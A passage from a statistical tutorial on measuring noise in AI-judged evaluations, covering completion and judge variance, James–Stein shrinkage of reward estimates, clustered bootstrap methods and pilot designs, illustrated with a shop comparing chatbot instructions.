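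### How much answers vary when there is no judge

On Wang's automatically scored benchmarks, varying answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions, but how much more differed widely.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered every problem about 1,000 times. When two models were compared on the same problems, the standard error from varying answers was about twice the standard error from the choice of problems, so the variance was about four times as large. The ratio of the two standard errors was about six when two versions of one model in training were compared on software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

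On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the larger source of noise also depended on temperature. At temperature 0.8, variation among a model's answers to the same question contributed more noise than the choice of questions, and at 0.2 it contributed less. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures. At the lower temperature, a model is more consistently right or wrong on each question, so its score depends more on which questions the test contains.

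Completion noise also depends on the strength of the model. If a model answers a proportion p of questions correctly, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Wang uses a beta distribution to model how accuracy varies from question to question. In the version that fits the total noise well, half of the variance is completion noise, which comes from different answers to the same question. Completion noise is then 0.125 for a model with 50% accuracy, 0.045 at 90% and 0.010 at 98%. It may fall faster in practice, because stronger models were more often nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given question. All the data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang leaves open whether the findings hold for other kinds of evaluation.

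### What decides which noise is larger?

Judge noise can differ by a large factor between judges, and between settings of the same judge. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma 4 31B reason before giving its verdict, the chance that two identical calls disagreed rose from 1.3% to 9.3%. This may be because a longer text has more points at which two calls can diverge. But the noisier verdicts were on average closer to the known correct choices, so judge noise alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge.

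Flip rates also depend on the task, though not in the same way for every judge. In Yagubyan's study, question type explained about 31% of the variation in flip rates between questions, and the choice between the two judges explained almost none. Both judges had flip rates below 5% on factual knowledge and role-play. GPT-4o mini's flip rate was 11% on reasoning and 39% on coding, while GPT-4.1 mini's was 32% on reasoning and 22% on coding. The study had only two to four questions of each type, so these differences could be chance.

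Unclear tasks make judging noisier. When Ayyagari had the judges score second-turn MT-Bench answers without seeing the first turn, the standard deviation of Gemini's repeated scores was 0.21 points, compared with 0.11 on first-turn answers. Open-ended tasks probably also make answers more varied, so we can't tell from the task alone which kind of noise is larger.

The scoring scale affects the two kinds of noise differently. In the Office benchmark, an answer's score combines about 45 yes-or-no verdicts, and if the judges' errors on different claims are independent, they largely cancel within a single answer. Differences between answers cancel less, because a chatbot that misreads a table may get many related claims wrong at once. Shaik and colleagues expect the ratio of the two kinds of noise to depend on how finely the claims are divided and how many judges vote. A single score from 0 to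 10, like the one in the shop's test, doesn't average many verdicts, so judge noise should be a larger part of the total.

As the evaluated model gets stronger, completion noise should fall, but judge noise may not. In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores varied considerably even though the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Judge noise could therefore be larger than completion noise for a strong model, or for one that runs at low temperature and gives nearly the same answer every time. This fits the earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues that completion noise on MT-Bench was zero for two of five models. The Office benchmark cannot test this idea, because its three chatbots made between 46% and 59% of the claims, and p(1 − p) barely changes in that range.

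## How does shrinkage use the noise to correct a reward estimate?

Shrinkage should keep more of the refund instruction's one-point lead when the noise variance, V, is small compared with τ², the variance of the instructions' true rewards. With four replies judged four times each, the two are close, since the standard error is 0.53 points and the standard deviation of the true rewards is 0.5.

### Deriving the fraction to keep

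Suppose the shop keeps a fraction b of every deviation, so that its estimate for candidate i is

μ + b(X̄_i − μ)

The observed deviation is the candidate effect a_i plus noise, which makes the error of the estimate b × noise − (1 − b)a_i. If the noise is uncorrelated with the candidate effects, the average squared error over the group is

b²V + (1 − b)²τ²

The first term is the noise that stays in the estimate, and the second is the real difference that the correction removes. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best compromise:

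w = τ²/(τ² + V)

For the shop, w = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.281) = 0.471, so the refund instruction's estimate falls from 8 to 7.47. Substituting w into the error formula gives an average squared error of wV = 0.132, down from 0.281 without shrinkage.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the true rewards and the noise are both normally distributed. The posterior mean, the average true reward given the observed score, weights the group mean and the observed average by their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. The group mean has precision 1/0.25 = 4 and the observed average has 1/0.281 = 3.56, so the observed average gets a weight of 3.56/7.56 = 0.471. The posterior standard deviation is √0.132 = 0.36, so the chance that the refund instruction really is better than average is about 90%.

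The first derivation compared only rules that keep the same fraction of every deviation. The Bayesian version shows that, under normal distributions, no other rule has a lower average squared error than the best of these. Judge scores that cluster near the top of the scale are far from normal, and for them a rule that treats high and low averages differently might do better.

The three ways of spending 16 judge calls lead to very different corrections:

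| Replies × calls per reply | V | w | Estimate for an observed 8 | Average squared error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 1.031 | 0.195 | 7.20 | 0.201 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.281 | 0.471 | 7.47 | 0.132 |
| 16 × 1 | 0.094 | 0.727 | 7.73 | 0.068 |

If the shop ignored the scores and gave every instruction a 7, its average squared error would be τ², or 0.25. The raw averages from the first two designs have larger errors than that. Shrunken averages always have smaller errors, but shrinkage doesn't make up for a poor design. Judging 16 replies once each gives an error of 0.094 without any correction, which is lower than the 4 × 4 design's corrected error of 0.132.

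To score a single reply, the shop can shrink that reply's score towards the long-run score of its instruction. The spread is now the variance between replies, σ_C², and the only noise is the judge's. With one judge call, w = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667, and with four calls, w = 1/(1 + 0.125) = 0.889. If the warm instruction's long-run score is 7.5 and one of its replies gets a 9 on a single call, the estimate for that reply is 8.5. Large differences between replies therefore raise w when the shop scores replies and lower it when the shop rates instructions.

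### From school tests to baseball

In *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, Kelley (1927) gave teachers this formula for estimating a pupil's true ability. In his example, Mary Doe scores 90 on a reading test with a class mean of 66 and a reliability of 0.75. Her regressed score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 66 = 84. The probable error, meaning the size that half of all errors fall below, drops from 5.4 points to 4.6.

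Kelley's reliability was the correlation between pupils' scores on two similar forms of a test. The shop's w is also a correlation between two such measurements. If the shop ran its whole test twice with new replies, an instruction's two averages would share only its candidate effect. Their covariance would be τ² and each would have variance τ² + V, so their correlation would be τ²/(τ² + V), which is w.

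Stein reached shrinkage by another route, without assuming that the true values came from any distribution. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that when someone estimates three or more means at once, using each observed average as its own estimate is not the best policy. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, supplied a simple formula that does better. It moves N observed averages towards a point chosen in advance and keeps the fraction

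1 − (N − 2)V/S

of each deviation, where S is the sum of the squared deviations from that point.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explained how the James–Stein estimate relates to the Bayesian formula. If the true values come from a normal distribution centred on the chosen point, (N − 2)V/S is an unbiased estimate of V/(τ² + V), which is 1 − w. The James–Stein estimate is therefore the Bayesian estimate with that fraction estimated from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. When the group's own mean replaces the fixed point, N − 2 becomes N − 3.

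Efron and Morris tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players, using each player's batting average over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. The formula kept about 21% of each player's deviation from the group average. On a scale that equalised the players' variances, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Efron and Morris (1977) later presented the result to general readers as "Stein's paradox", the paradox being that the estimate for one batter depends on how the others did.

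### What the James–Stein theorem guarantees

If the averages are independent and normally distributed with the same known variance, the theorem guarantees that James–Stein estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. The guarantee requires at least three averages for shrinkage towards a fixed point and at least four for shrinkage towards the group mean.

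This is a stronger claim than the derivation of w supports, because the theorem holds for any one set of true values, while the derivation shows only an improvement on average over candidates drawn from a group with spread τ². The formula is safe because the amount of shrinkage depends on S. If the true values are far apart, S is large and the averages hardly move. If they all equal the chosen point, the expected total error falls from NV to 2V.

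The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for a particular candidate can get much worse. Efron and Morris put the worst case at about N/4 times the error of the raw average, or 4.5 times for 18 players.

The assumption of a known variance matters less. James and Stein also treated a common variance estimated from separate data with n degrees of freedom, and the best correction is then n/(n + 2) times as large. Ten instructions with four replies each give the shop 30 degrees of freedom, so it should reduce the correction by about 6%. For averages that are not normal, they stated without proof that some form of shrinkage still helps, under conditions that scores on a bounded scale meet, but they had no explicit formula to recommend.

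Unequal variances are a bigger problem. Estimators that keep the guarantee when variances differ shrink noisy averages less than precise ones, which Morris and Lysy (2012) call a "reversed shrinkage defect". The formula for w shrinks noisy averages more, because a larger V means a smaller w. Someone who uses a different w for each candidate therefore assumes that the true rewards come from a common distribution, and can expect an improvement only on average over that distribution.

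### Who loses from shrinkage

Consider a candidate whose true reward lies a_i above or below the group mean. Its raw average has an expected squared error of V. After shrinkage, the error is

w²V + (1 − w)²a_i²

Shrinkage makes the estimate worse when this exceeds V, which happens when a_i² > V(1 + w)/(1 − w). Substituting the formula for w turns this into

|a_i| > √(2τ² + V)

With four replies judged four times each, shrinkage increases the expected squared error for instructions whose true reward is more than √(0.5 + 0.281) = 0.88 points from the mean. If true rewards are normally distributed, this affects about 8% of instructions, half of them unusually good and half unusually bad. For example, an instruction with a true reward of 8 gets an average estimate of 7.47, and its expected squared error rises from 0.281 to 0.343. When there is less noise, shrinkage increases the error for more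 instructions, but by a smaller amount. With 16 replies judged once each, the limit is 0.77 points and about 12% of instructions lie beyond it.

The shop should still lower the estimate for every instruction that averages 8. Most of these instructions have a true reward below 8 and scored that high partly by luck, so lowering all of them is right on average. This makes the estimate less accurate for the few whose true reward is 8, but the scores alone can't identify them.

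Outside knowledge can sometimes identify an estimate that shrinkage will make worse. Roberto Clemente batted .400 in the early games, and shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season. In their textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, Efron and Hastie treated the players' later averages as their true abilities and simulated 1,000 early seasons of 90 attempts each. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by 39% but gave worse estimates for four players, the two best and the two worst. For Clemente, the typical error rose from .049 to .077, and all 1,000 shrunken estimates were too low. They note that a baseball fan would have known that Clemente had led the league in previous years and did not belong in a pool with 17 ordinary hitters.

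One compromise is to limit how far any estimate can move. Efron and Morris's version kept 80% of the overall reduction in error and cut the largest possible error for a single player from 4.60 times the raw average's error to 1.52 times. Efron and Hastie capped the movement at one standard error, which reduced Clemente's typical error to .056. With the same cap, an instruction that averages 9 in the shop's test would fall to 8.47, instead of the 7.94 that full shrinkage would give.

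Shrunken estimates are also less spread out than the true rewards, because their variance is wτ², so they give a poor estimate of how many candidates pass a threshold. Among 1,000 instructions with normally distributed true rewards, about 23 would have a true reward above 8. In the 4 × 4 design, about 85 raw averages would be above 8, but only about two shrunken estimates would be.

### When shrinkage changes the ranking

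If every candidate has the same V, shrinkage multiplies every deviation by the same positive number, so the candidates' order doesn't change. A shop that only wants to install the top-scoring instruction gains nothing from it. Shrinkage helps when the size of the lead matters. For example, if refunds cost enough that they are worth offering only for an improvement of at least 0.6 points, a raw lead of 1 would justify them, but a shrunken lead of 0.47 would not.

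Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two instructions when one average is noisier than the other. Suppose the shop adds a late instruction and has time for only two replies, each judged once. The late instruction's V is 1/2 + 0.5/2 = 0.75, so its w is 0.25, and an average one point above the group mean shrinks to +0.25. An older instruction with 16 replies, each judged once, averages only 0.6 points above the mean, but its w is 0.727, so it shrinks only to +0.44 and now ranks higher. Under the normal model, the older instruction has about a 64% chance of being the better one, so the shop might prefer to collect more replies before choosing.

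Efron and Morris found a more extreme case in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29.3% above the rate expected from its residents' ages, but the standard error was 30.4 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The city with the second-highest rate was 21.4% above its expected rate with a standard error of 3.9 points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate only to 19.2%.

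Instructions can differ in noise even when they have the same number of replies and judge calls, since an instruction with a fixed template has a smaller V than one that lets the chatbot write freely. In principle, each instruction should have its own w. But a variance estimated from four replies is very rough, and separate estimates could reorder the instructions by chance. Pooling the variance estimates avoids this, but it shrinks the reward estimate too much for the template instruction and too little for the freer one.

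### Estimating the spread of true rewards

The shop can't observe τ² directly, because the observed averages vary partly through noise. Their variance is τ² + V in expectation, so the natural estimate is

τ̂² = variance of the observed averages − V

If ten instructions' averages have a variance of 0.53, subtracting 0.28 gives a τ̂² of 0.25. This estimate is imprecise because there are so few candidates. If the averages are normally distributed, the variance of ten of them has a standard error of about 47% of its value, so τ̂² has a standard error of 0.25, as large as the estimate.

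The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number. With the shop's true values and V known exactly, this would happen about 29% of the time with five instructions, 15% with ten and 0.3% with fifty. The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, which makes w zero and gives every candidate the group mean. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (Yu, Kothawade and colleagues, 2025) uses this remedy when shrinking reward averages in training. Efron and Morris cut off the James–Stein fraction in the same way, which always lowers the total expected error. Without the cutoff, a negative fraction would put above-average candidates below the mean.

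An estimate of zero is weak evidence that the candidates are equally good, since about 15% of tests would produce that estimate even though the shop's instructions do differ. A fully Bayesian analysis avoids the all-or-nothing result by putting a prior on τ² and averaging over its plausible values. Morris and Lysy use such a prior on data comparing hospitals.

Even when τ̂² is positive, dividing by a noisy variance makes the correction too strong on average. For ten candidates, the simple estimate of 1 − w is too large by a factor of 9/7. Using N − 3 in the James–Stein formula removes this error. It also makes the correction zero for three candidates, so the method needs at least four.

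Efron and Hastie give the expected total error when both the group mean and the fraction are estimated from the data. It implies that shrinkage with N candidates achieves 1 − 3/N of the improvement it would make if μ and τ² were known. That is 25% with four candidates, 70% with ten and 90% with thirty. For the shop's ten instructions in the 4 × 4 design, the average squared error would fall from 0.281 to 0.177, compared with 0.132 if μ and τ² were known.

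### Choosing the group to shrink towards

Suppose half the instructions came from the shop's staff and average 7, and the other half came from an outside agency and average 6. With the same w of 0.471, an instruction that scores 8 gets an estimate of 7.47 if it came from the staff and 6.94 if it came from the agency. *Kelley's Paradox* (Wainer, 2000) discusses this feature of Kelley's equation, which moves a score towards the mean of the examinee's group, so two pupils with identical scores can get different estimates.

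Both of the shop's estimates could be right. If agency instructions really are worse on average, an 8 from the agency is more likely to be luck. The group should contain only candidates that the shop had no reason to rank before seeing their scores. Clemente did not meet this condition because his record was already known.

Narrower groups have more relevant means but fewer members. Splitting ten instructions into two groups of five reduces the achievable share of the improvement from 70% to 40%. The split is worthwhile only if the two group means differ enough, which the shop may find hard to judge from five noisy averages in each group.

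### Why reliability does not carry over to other candidates

w depends on more than the judge, so reusing it in another setting can mislead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, can be treated as a property of the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against checklists of ten claims each. KR-20 treats the ten verdicts on an answer as repeated measurements of it, so its noise comes largely from which claims are on the checklist, whereas the shop's noise comes mostly from which replies the chatbot wrote.

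Zhu built the answers from known claims, so the correct verdicts were available. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of Haiku's verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 when computed from Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 when computed from the correct ones. Reading 0.52 as a measure of Haiku's consistency would therefore give a perfect judge the same score. The two values were this close partly by coincidence, because Haiku's errors clustered within answers and questions. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47.

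Zhu then ran a simulation that held the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed. Each answer's chance of containing a claim came from a range centred on 50%, and Zhu varied the width of that range.

| Width of the range | Spread (τ²) | Noise (V) | τ²/(τ² + V) | KR-20 in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.0027 | 0.0247 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
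| 0.4 | 0.0109 | 0.0239 | 0.314 | 0.317 |
| 0.6 | 0.0246 | 0.0225 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 0.8 | 0.0437 | 0.0206 | 0.680 | 0.679 |

The three middle columns are calculated from Zhu's description of the simulation, and the formula for w reproduces the results almost exactly. From the top row to the bottom, the noise variance changes by less than a fifth, while the coefficient rises from almost zero to 0.68. KR-20 can also be higher for a judge that makes more errors. It was 0.451 at a width of 0.6 with 10% errors, and 0.457 at a width of 0.8 with 20% errors.

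The simulated judge made its errors independently and in both directions, but Haiku almost always erred by accepting claims that were absent. When Zhu simulated only errors of that kind, the range was nearly the same, from 0.01 to 0.67.

Shrinking with a w borrowed from another set of instructions can make the estimates worse than the raw averages. Suppose the shop reuses its w of 0.471 on a more varied set, with a τ² of 1. Keeping only 0.471 of each deviation gives an average squared error of 0.343, compared with 0.281 for the raw averages and 0.220 for the correct w of 0.78. On a set of very similar instructions, with a τ² of 0.05, the borrowed w still improves on the raw averages, with an error of 0.076, but the correct w of 0.15 would reduce it to 0.042.

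Fixed thresholds for reliability have the same weakness. Zhu criticises a study by Choi and colleagues that takes a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. The shop's 4 × 4 test has a reliability of 0.471, and a noiseless judge would raise it only to 0.5, because the remaining noise comes from the replies.

Kelley likewise warned teachers in 1927 that a reliability coefficient is of little use without the spread of the group it came from, and advised them to combine the two into a standard error for the individual score. The shop can similarly record V and estimate τ² again for each new set of instructions. It can reuse V as long as the judge, the test design and the variability of the replies stay the same.

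## What do re-judging, new completions and the bootstrap each reveal?

The shop needs an estimate of V before it can shrink anything. It can get one by repeating the test, but the estimate will include only the noise from the steps it repeats.

Re-judging the same four replies to an instruction leaves the completion effects unchanged, so the average has a variance of only σ_J²/(mk) = 0.031, a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Generating new replies changes both the completion effects and the call errors, so the average has the full variance V = 0.281, a standard deviation of 0.53 points.

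The gap between two runs has twice the variance of a single run, because both contain noise. An average of 8 will typically move by about 0.25 points after re-judging and 0.75 after regeneration. If the instruction was picked because it scored highest, its average will usually fall after regeneration. A team that only re-judges could easily believe its averages are accurate to a few tenths of a point.

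Regeneration also misses noise from any step it doesn't repeat. If the new replies all answer the same customer message, they don't show how the instruction would do on other messages. Wang makes this point about training curves, which plot a model's benchmark score during training. Every point on the curve comes from the same questions, so the fluctuations show the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions.

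The shop can estimate V without rerunning its whole test, because the four replies in a single test are already regenerations of one another. Even with four complete runs, the 16 reply averages give a better estimate of V than the four overall averages, because they provide 15 degrees of freedom instead of three. Wang recommends the same approach for benchmarks.

### How the wrong noise variance weakens the correction

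To find w, the shop estimates τ² by subtracting its estimate of V from the variance of the instructions' averages. That variance has an expected value of 0.25 + 0.281 = 0.531. If the estimate of V leaves out some noise, the shop counts that noise in τ² as a real difference between instructions. The table shows the results when the variance of the averages equals its expected value.

| Source of the estimate of V | V | τ² | w | Estimate for an observed 8 | Squared error the shop expects | Actual squared error |
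|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of the four replies | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.471 | 7.47 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 16 scores treated as independent | 0.081 | 0.450 | 0.847 | 7.85 | 0.069 | 0.208 |
| Re-judging only | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.941 | 7.94 | 0.029 | 0.250 |

The 0.081 in the second row is 1.3, the expected sample variance of the 16 scores, divided by 16. This calculation leaves out the correlation between scores that share a reply. Miller's clustered standard errors account for such correlations, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) provides these standard errors for evaluations that sample several answers per item.

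With re-judging alone, the correction is almost zero. It would lead the shop to expect an error of 0.029, but the actual error is 0.250, as large as if the shop had ignored the scores and given every instruction a 7.

The reliability of 0.941 describes how well the 16 scores measure these particular four replies, not how well they measure the instruction. The intraclass correlations that Yagubyan calculated from repeated judgings of fixed answers also describe how well the scores measure particular replies. In the shop's test, one judge call has a reliability of 1.25/1.75 = 0.71 as a measure of the reply and 0.25/1.75 = 0.14 as a measure of the instruction. Anyone who quotes a judge's reliability should therefore say whether it applies to the reply or the instruction.

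### Bootstrapping scores that share a reply

The bootstrap can estimate V from the scores the shop already has, but the result depends on which units it draws. Drawing 16 individual scores with replacement from the original 16 again wrongly treats them as independent, and gives an expected variance of 0.076.

*Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data*, a guide from Vanderbilt University's biostatistics department, describes two methods that account for the grouping of scores by reply. The cluster bootstrap draws four replies with replacement and keeps all the scores of each reply it draws. The multi-stage bootstrap draws replies in the same way, then draws four judge calls with replacement from each reply.

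The cluster bootstrap gives too small a variance when there are few replies. The variance of a mean of m draws is the variance of the set they come from, divided by m. That set is the m observed reply averages, and its variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by m, whereas an unbiased estimate would divide by m − 1. The expected result is therefore

(m − 1)/m × V = ¾ × 0.281 = 0.211

The shortfall arises because the replies lie closer to their own mean than to the instruction's true reward.

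Resampling the judge calls as well adds (k − 1)/k × σ_J²/(mk) = 0.023, for a total of 0.234. This is closer to 0.281, but only because two errors partly cancel. Resampling so few replies underestimates the variance, while resampling the judge calls counts most of the judge noise a second time, since the reply averages already contain it. With 40 replies judged four times each, the underestimate almost disappears, and the multi-stage bootstrap gives 0.0298 when V is 0.0281. If there were no completion noise, it would give about 1.75 times V.

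*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared the two methods in simulations of texts grouped by author. The multi-stage version was more accurate when each author had a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had only a few. The excess width fits the arithmetic, since the second stage recounts noise already present in each author's average, and an average of fewer texts contains more of that noise.

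For the cluster bootstrap, applied researchers often cite Davison and Hinkley's textbook and Field and Welsh's paper *Bootstrapping clustered data* (2007). McCullagh had earlier reached negative conclusions about bootstraps that make no assumptions about the distribution of such data. Field and Welsh showed that the cluster bootstrap is consistent under a random-effect model, the type used here for the shop's scores. This means that the estimate approaches the right value as the number of clusters grows, but with only four replies it is a quarter too low.

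### What to do when there are few replies

The shop can correct the variance by multiplying the cluster bootstrap's result by m/(m − 1), or by drawing three replies in each resample instead of four. Either correction raises the expected value to 0.281. Without one, the shop would get a w of 0.60 instead of 0.47.

Miller's formula for clustered standard errors has nearly the same bias, with an expected variance of 0.216 for the shop's 16 scores. The bias is negligible on the reading test DROP, where Miller applied the formula to 588 passages.

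A confidence interval needs a further correction, because a variance estimated from four replies is very uncertain. If the reply averages are normally distributed, a 95% interval should extend 3.18 standard errors either side of the average, not 1.96. Pooling the variances of ten instructions reduces this to 2.04. A bootstrap interval taken from the percentiles of the resampled averages doesn't include this correction, and drawing more resamples doesn't help, since four replies can form only 35 different resamples.

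*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models change during training, had this problem with a nested bootstrap of 10,000 draws. Its test prompts came from only three or four sentence templates, and resampling three templates with replacement can produce only ten different combinations. The paper warns that the nested bootstrap's intervals rest on few top-level groups, and it also reports intervals from a bootstrap of items.

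Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the cluster bootstrap with few clusters. In one benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, many school mathematics problems share a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured coverage, which is how often a nominal 95% interval contained the score on the full pool. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates had only 51% coverage. On 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 91% with eight code repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one.

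Qiu corrects the naive interval by estimating the correlation ρ from other data and multiplying the interval's width by √(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of problems per template. With ρ = 0.74 and ten problems per template, the factor is 2.77. The correction restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic when the score was the average success rate. But when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was still only 76% with ten templates. The first result is more relevant to the shop, whose scores are averages. With four calls per reply and ρ = 2/3, the shop's factor is √3 = 1.73.

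Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally against using standard errors based on the central limit theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of right-or-wrong results with between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. When the questions came in clusters, Miller's clustered standard errors were too small, and only a Bayesian model with a term for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

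The simulation favoured the Bayesian model because the true accuracies came from the same prior that the model assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the model's coverage was still generally no worse than the standard method's.

They also point out that if a model gets every question right, the standard interval has zero width. Likewise, if each of the four replies happens to average 9, the shop's estimate of V for that instruction is zero and the instruction's w is 1. Pooling the variances over all the instructions avoids this.

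### Why a shrunken estimate looks too certain

Suppose the shop has the correct w of 0.471 and regenerates its test many times, shrinking the average each time. Multiplying a deviation by w multiplies its variance by w², so the shrunken estimate varies by

w²V = 0.062

The average squared error is wV = 0.132, more than twice as much. The difference of 0.070 is (1 − w)²τ², the average squared bias from pulling every instruction towards the group mean. Shrinkage pulls a given instruction in the same direction on every rerun, so this bias never shows up as variation between reruns.

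Reruns therefore capture only a share w of the squared error, in this case 47%. If the shop reports the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation over regenerations (0.25), its nominal 95% interval will contain the true reward for only about 82% of instructions, assuming normal distributions. If it uses the standard deviation over re-judgings instead, the interval will contain the true reward for only about 35% of instructions.

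The problem is worst for the noisiest designs, as the three ways of spending 16 judge calls show:

| Replies × calls per reply | Standard deviation over regenerations | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 16 × 1 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The design with one reply per instruction has the largest error but the most repeatable estimates, because it shrinks them strongly. At the extreme, a method that gave every instruction a 7 would produce identical results every time.

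For the same reason, the shop should combine repeated runs before shrinking. Suppose an instruction's true reward is 8 and the shop runs the test four times. If it shrinks each run separately and averages the results, the expected estimate is 7.47, and more runs won't change that. If it pools all 16 replies before shrinking, V falls to 0.070 and w rises to 0.78, so the expected estimate is 7.78. With enough replies, the pooled estimate would approach 8.

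### Which interval to report

The interval around a shrunken estimate should use the total error, wV. For the refund instruction, with an observed average of 8, this gives 7.47 ± 1.96 × √0.132, or 6.76 to 8.18. Under the normal model, such intervals contain the true reward for 95% of the instructions in the group.

That 95% is an average over the group. The interval contains the true reward more than 99% of the time for an instruction whose true reward is 7, exactly the group mean, but only about 77% of the time for one whose true reward is 8. If the shop needs a 95% guarantee for one particular instruction, it should report the raw average with its own interval, here 8 ± 1.04. This interval is wider, but if V is known, its coverage is the same whatever the true reward is.

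The narrower interval also assumes that the shop knows the group mean and w. With ten instructions, estimating both raises the average squared error to 0.177, so the margin should be about 0.82 instead of 0.71. An instruction far from the group mean needs an even wider margin, because an error in w changes its estimate more.

### Re-estimating w in each resample

The shop could try to include the uncertainty in w by recalculating w in every bootstrap resample. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for complicated estimators, and an average shrunk by an estimated fraction is one of these.

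Even if the shop knew V exactly, its estimate of w from ten instructions would range from 0 to 0.72 in the middle 90% of tests. An instruction one point above the group mean could therefore get an estimate anywhere from 7 to 7.72. Resamples that keep w fixed at 0.471 leave out this uncertainty in w.

But resampling replies within each instruction and recalculating w gives a value that is too high. The resampled averages vary around the observed averages, which already contain noise and have a variance of 0.531. The cluster bootstrap adds another 0.211, for a total of 0.742. When the shop subtracts 0.211 as noise, its estimate of the variance of true rewards is 0.531, more than twice the correct 0.25, and the recalculated w is about 0.72. The resamples also can't reveal the bias from shrinkage, because they contain no true rewards to compare the estimates with.

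A simulation from the fitted model solves both problems. The shop draws ten true rewards from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and τ², adds noise with the estimated V, and applies the whole correction, including estimating w. It then compares each shrunken estimate with the corresponding true reward. Over many simulations, the average squared difference includes noise, shrinkage bias and errors in w. With the shop's actual variances, this average would be about 0.177.

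This method fails if the estimate of τ² is zero, because all the simulated true rewards are then equal and shrinkage looks almost perfect. With so few candidates, a fully Bayesian analysis is safer.

### Estimating both variances from a pilot

To choose between more replies and more judge calls, the shop needs separate estimates of σ_J² and σ_C². A small pilot can supply both:

1. Generate m replies for each instruction and judge each reply k times, with m and k at least two. Make sure the service isn't returning stored answers.
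2. For each reply, calculate the variance of its k scores, dividing by k − 1. The average of these variances over all replies estimates σ_J².
3. For each instruction, calculate the variance of its m reply averages, dividing by m − 1. Average these variances over the instructions and call the result B.
4. Estimate σ_C² as B − σ_J²/k. If the result is negative, use zero.
5. Put both estimates into the formula for V with the m and k planned for the full test.

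Suppose one instruction's first reply scores 7 and 8 and its second scores 5 and 5. The variances within the replies are 0.5 and 0, so the estimate of σ_J² is their average, 0.25. The reply averages are 7.5 and 5, which gives B = 3.125 and an estimate for σ_C² of 3.125 − 0.125 = 3. The true values in the example are σ_J² = 0.5 and σ_C² = 1, so a single instruction is far too little data to estimate them.

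Skipping the subtraction in step 4 leaves an error that a larger pilot won't remove. Wang tested the equivalent step on MATH500, using five answers per question to estimate the variance that the choice of questions adds to a comparison of two models. Without the subtraction, that estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Zhu and colleagues reported completion variances of zero for two models on MT-Bench. These are probably estimates like the zeros in step 4, so the true values may be small and positive.

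With ten instructions, two replies each and two calls per reply, the pilot takes 40 judge calls. If the errors are normal, the estimate of σ_C² has a standard error of about 0.57, more than half the true value. Doubling the replies per instruction reduces this to 0.33, while doubling the calls per reply reduces it only to 0.50.

Qiu also found that a pilot needs enough independent groups. With six source questions, a GSM-Symbolic pilot's predictions of how much the score would vary were mostly between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15, the range was 11% too low to 16% too high, and Qiu recommends at least 15. That pilot needed 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one full evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only if someone reused the results. Earlier evaluations can serve as a pilot without new model calls. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three previous systems predicted the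 variation for a typical new system with a median error of 1%.

Reused variances can mislead if most of the variation came from one unusual group. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed automatic sentiment scores for answers about brands in eight languages. Differences between languages accounted for 26% of the variance. Leaving out the English answers reduced that share to 5% and lowered the total variance by 65%. The shop should repeat its calculation, leaving out one instruction at a time, before it relies on the pooled variances.

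## How far is the best-scoring candidate overrated?

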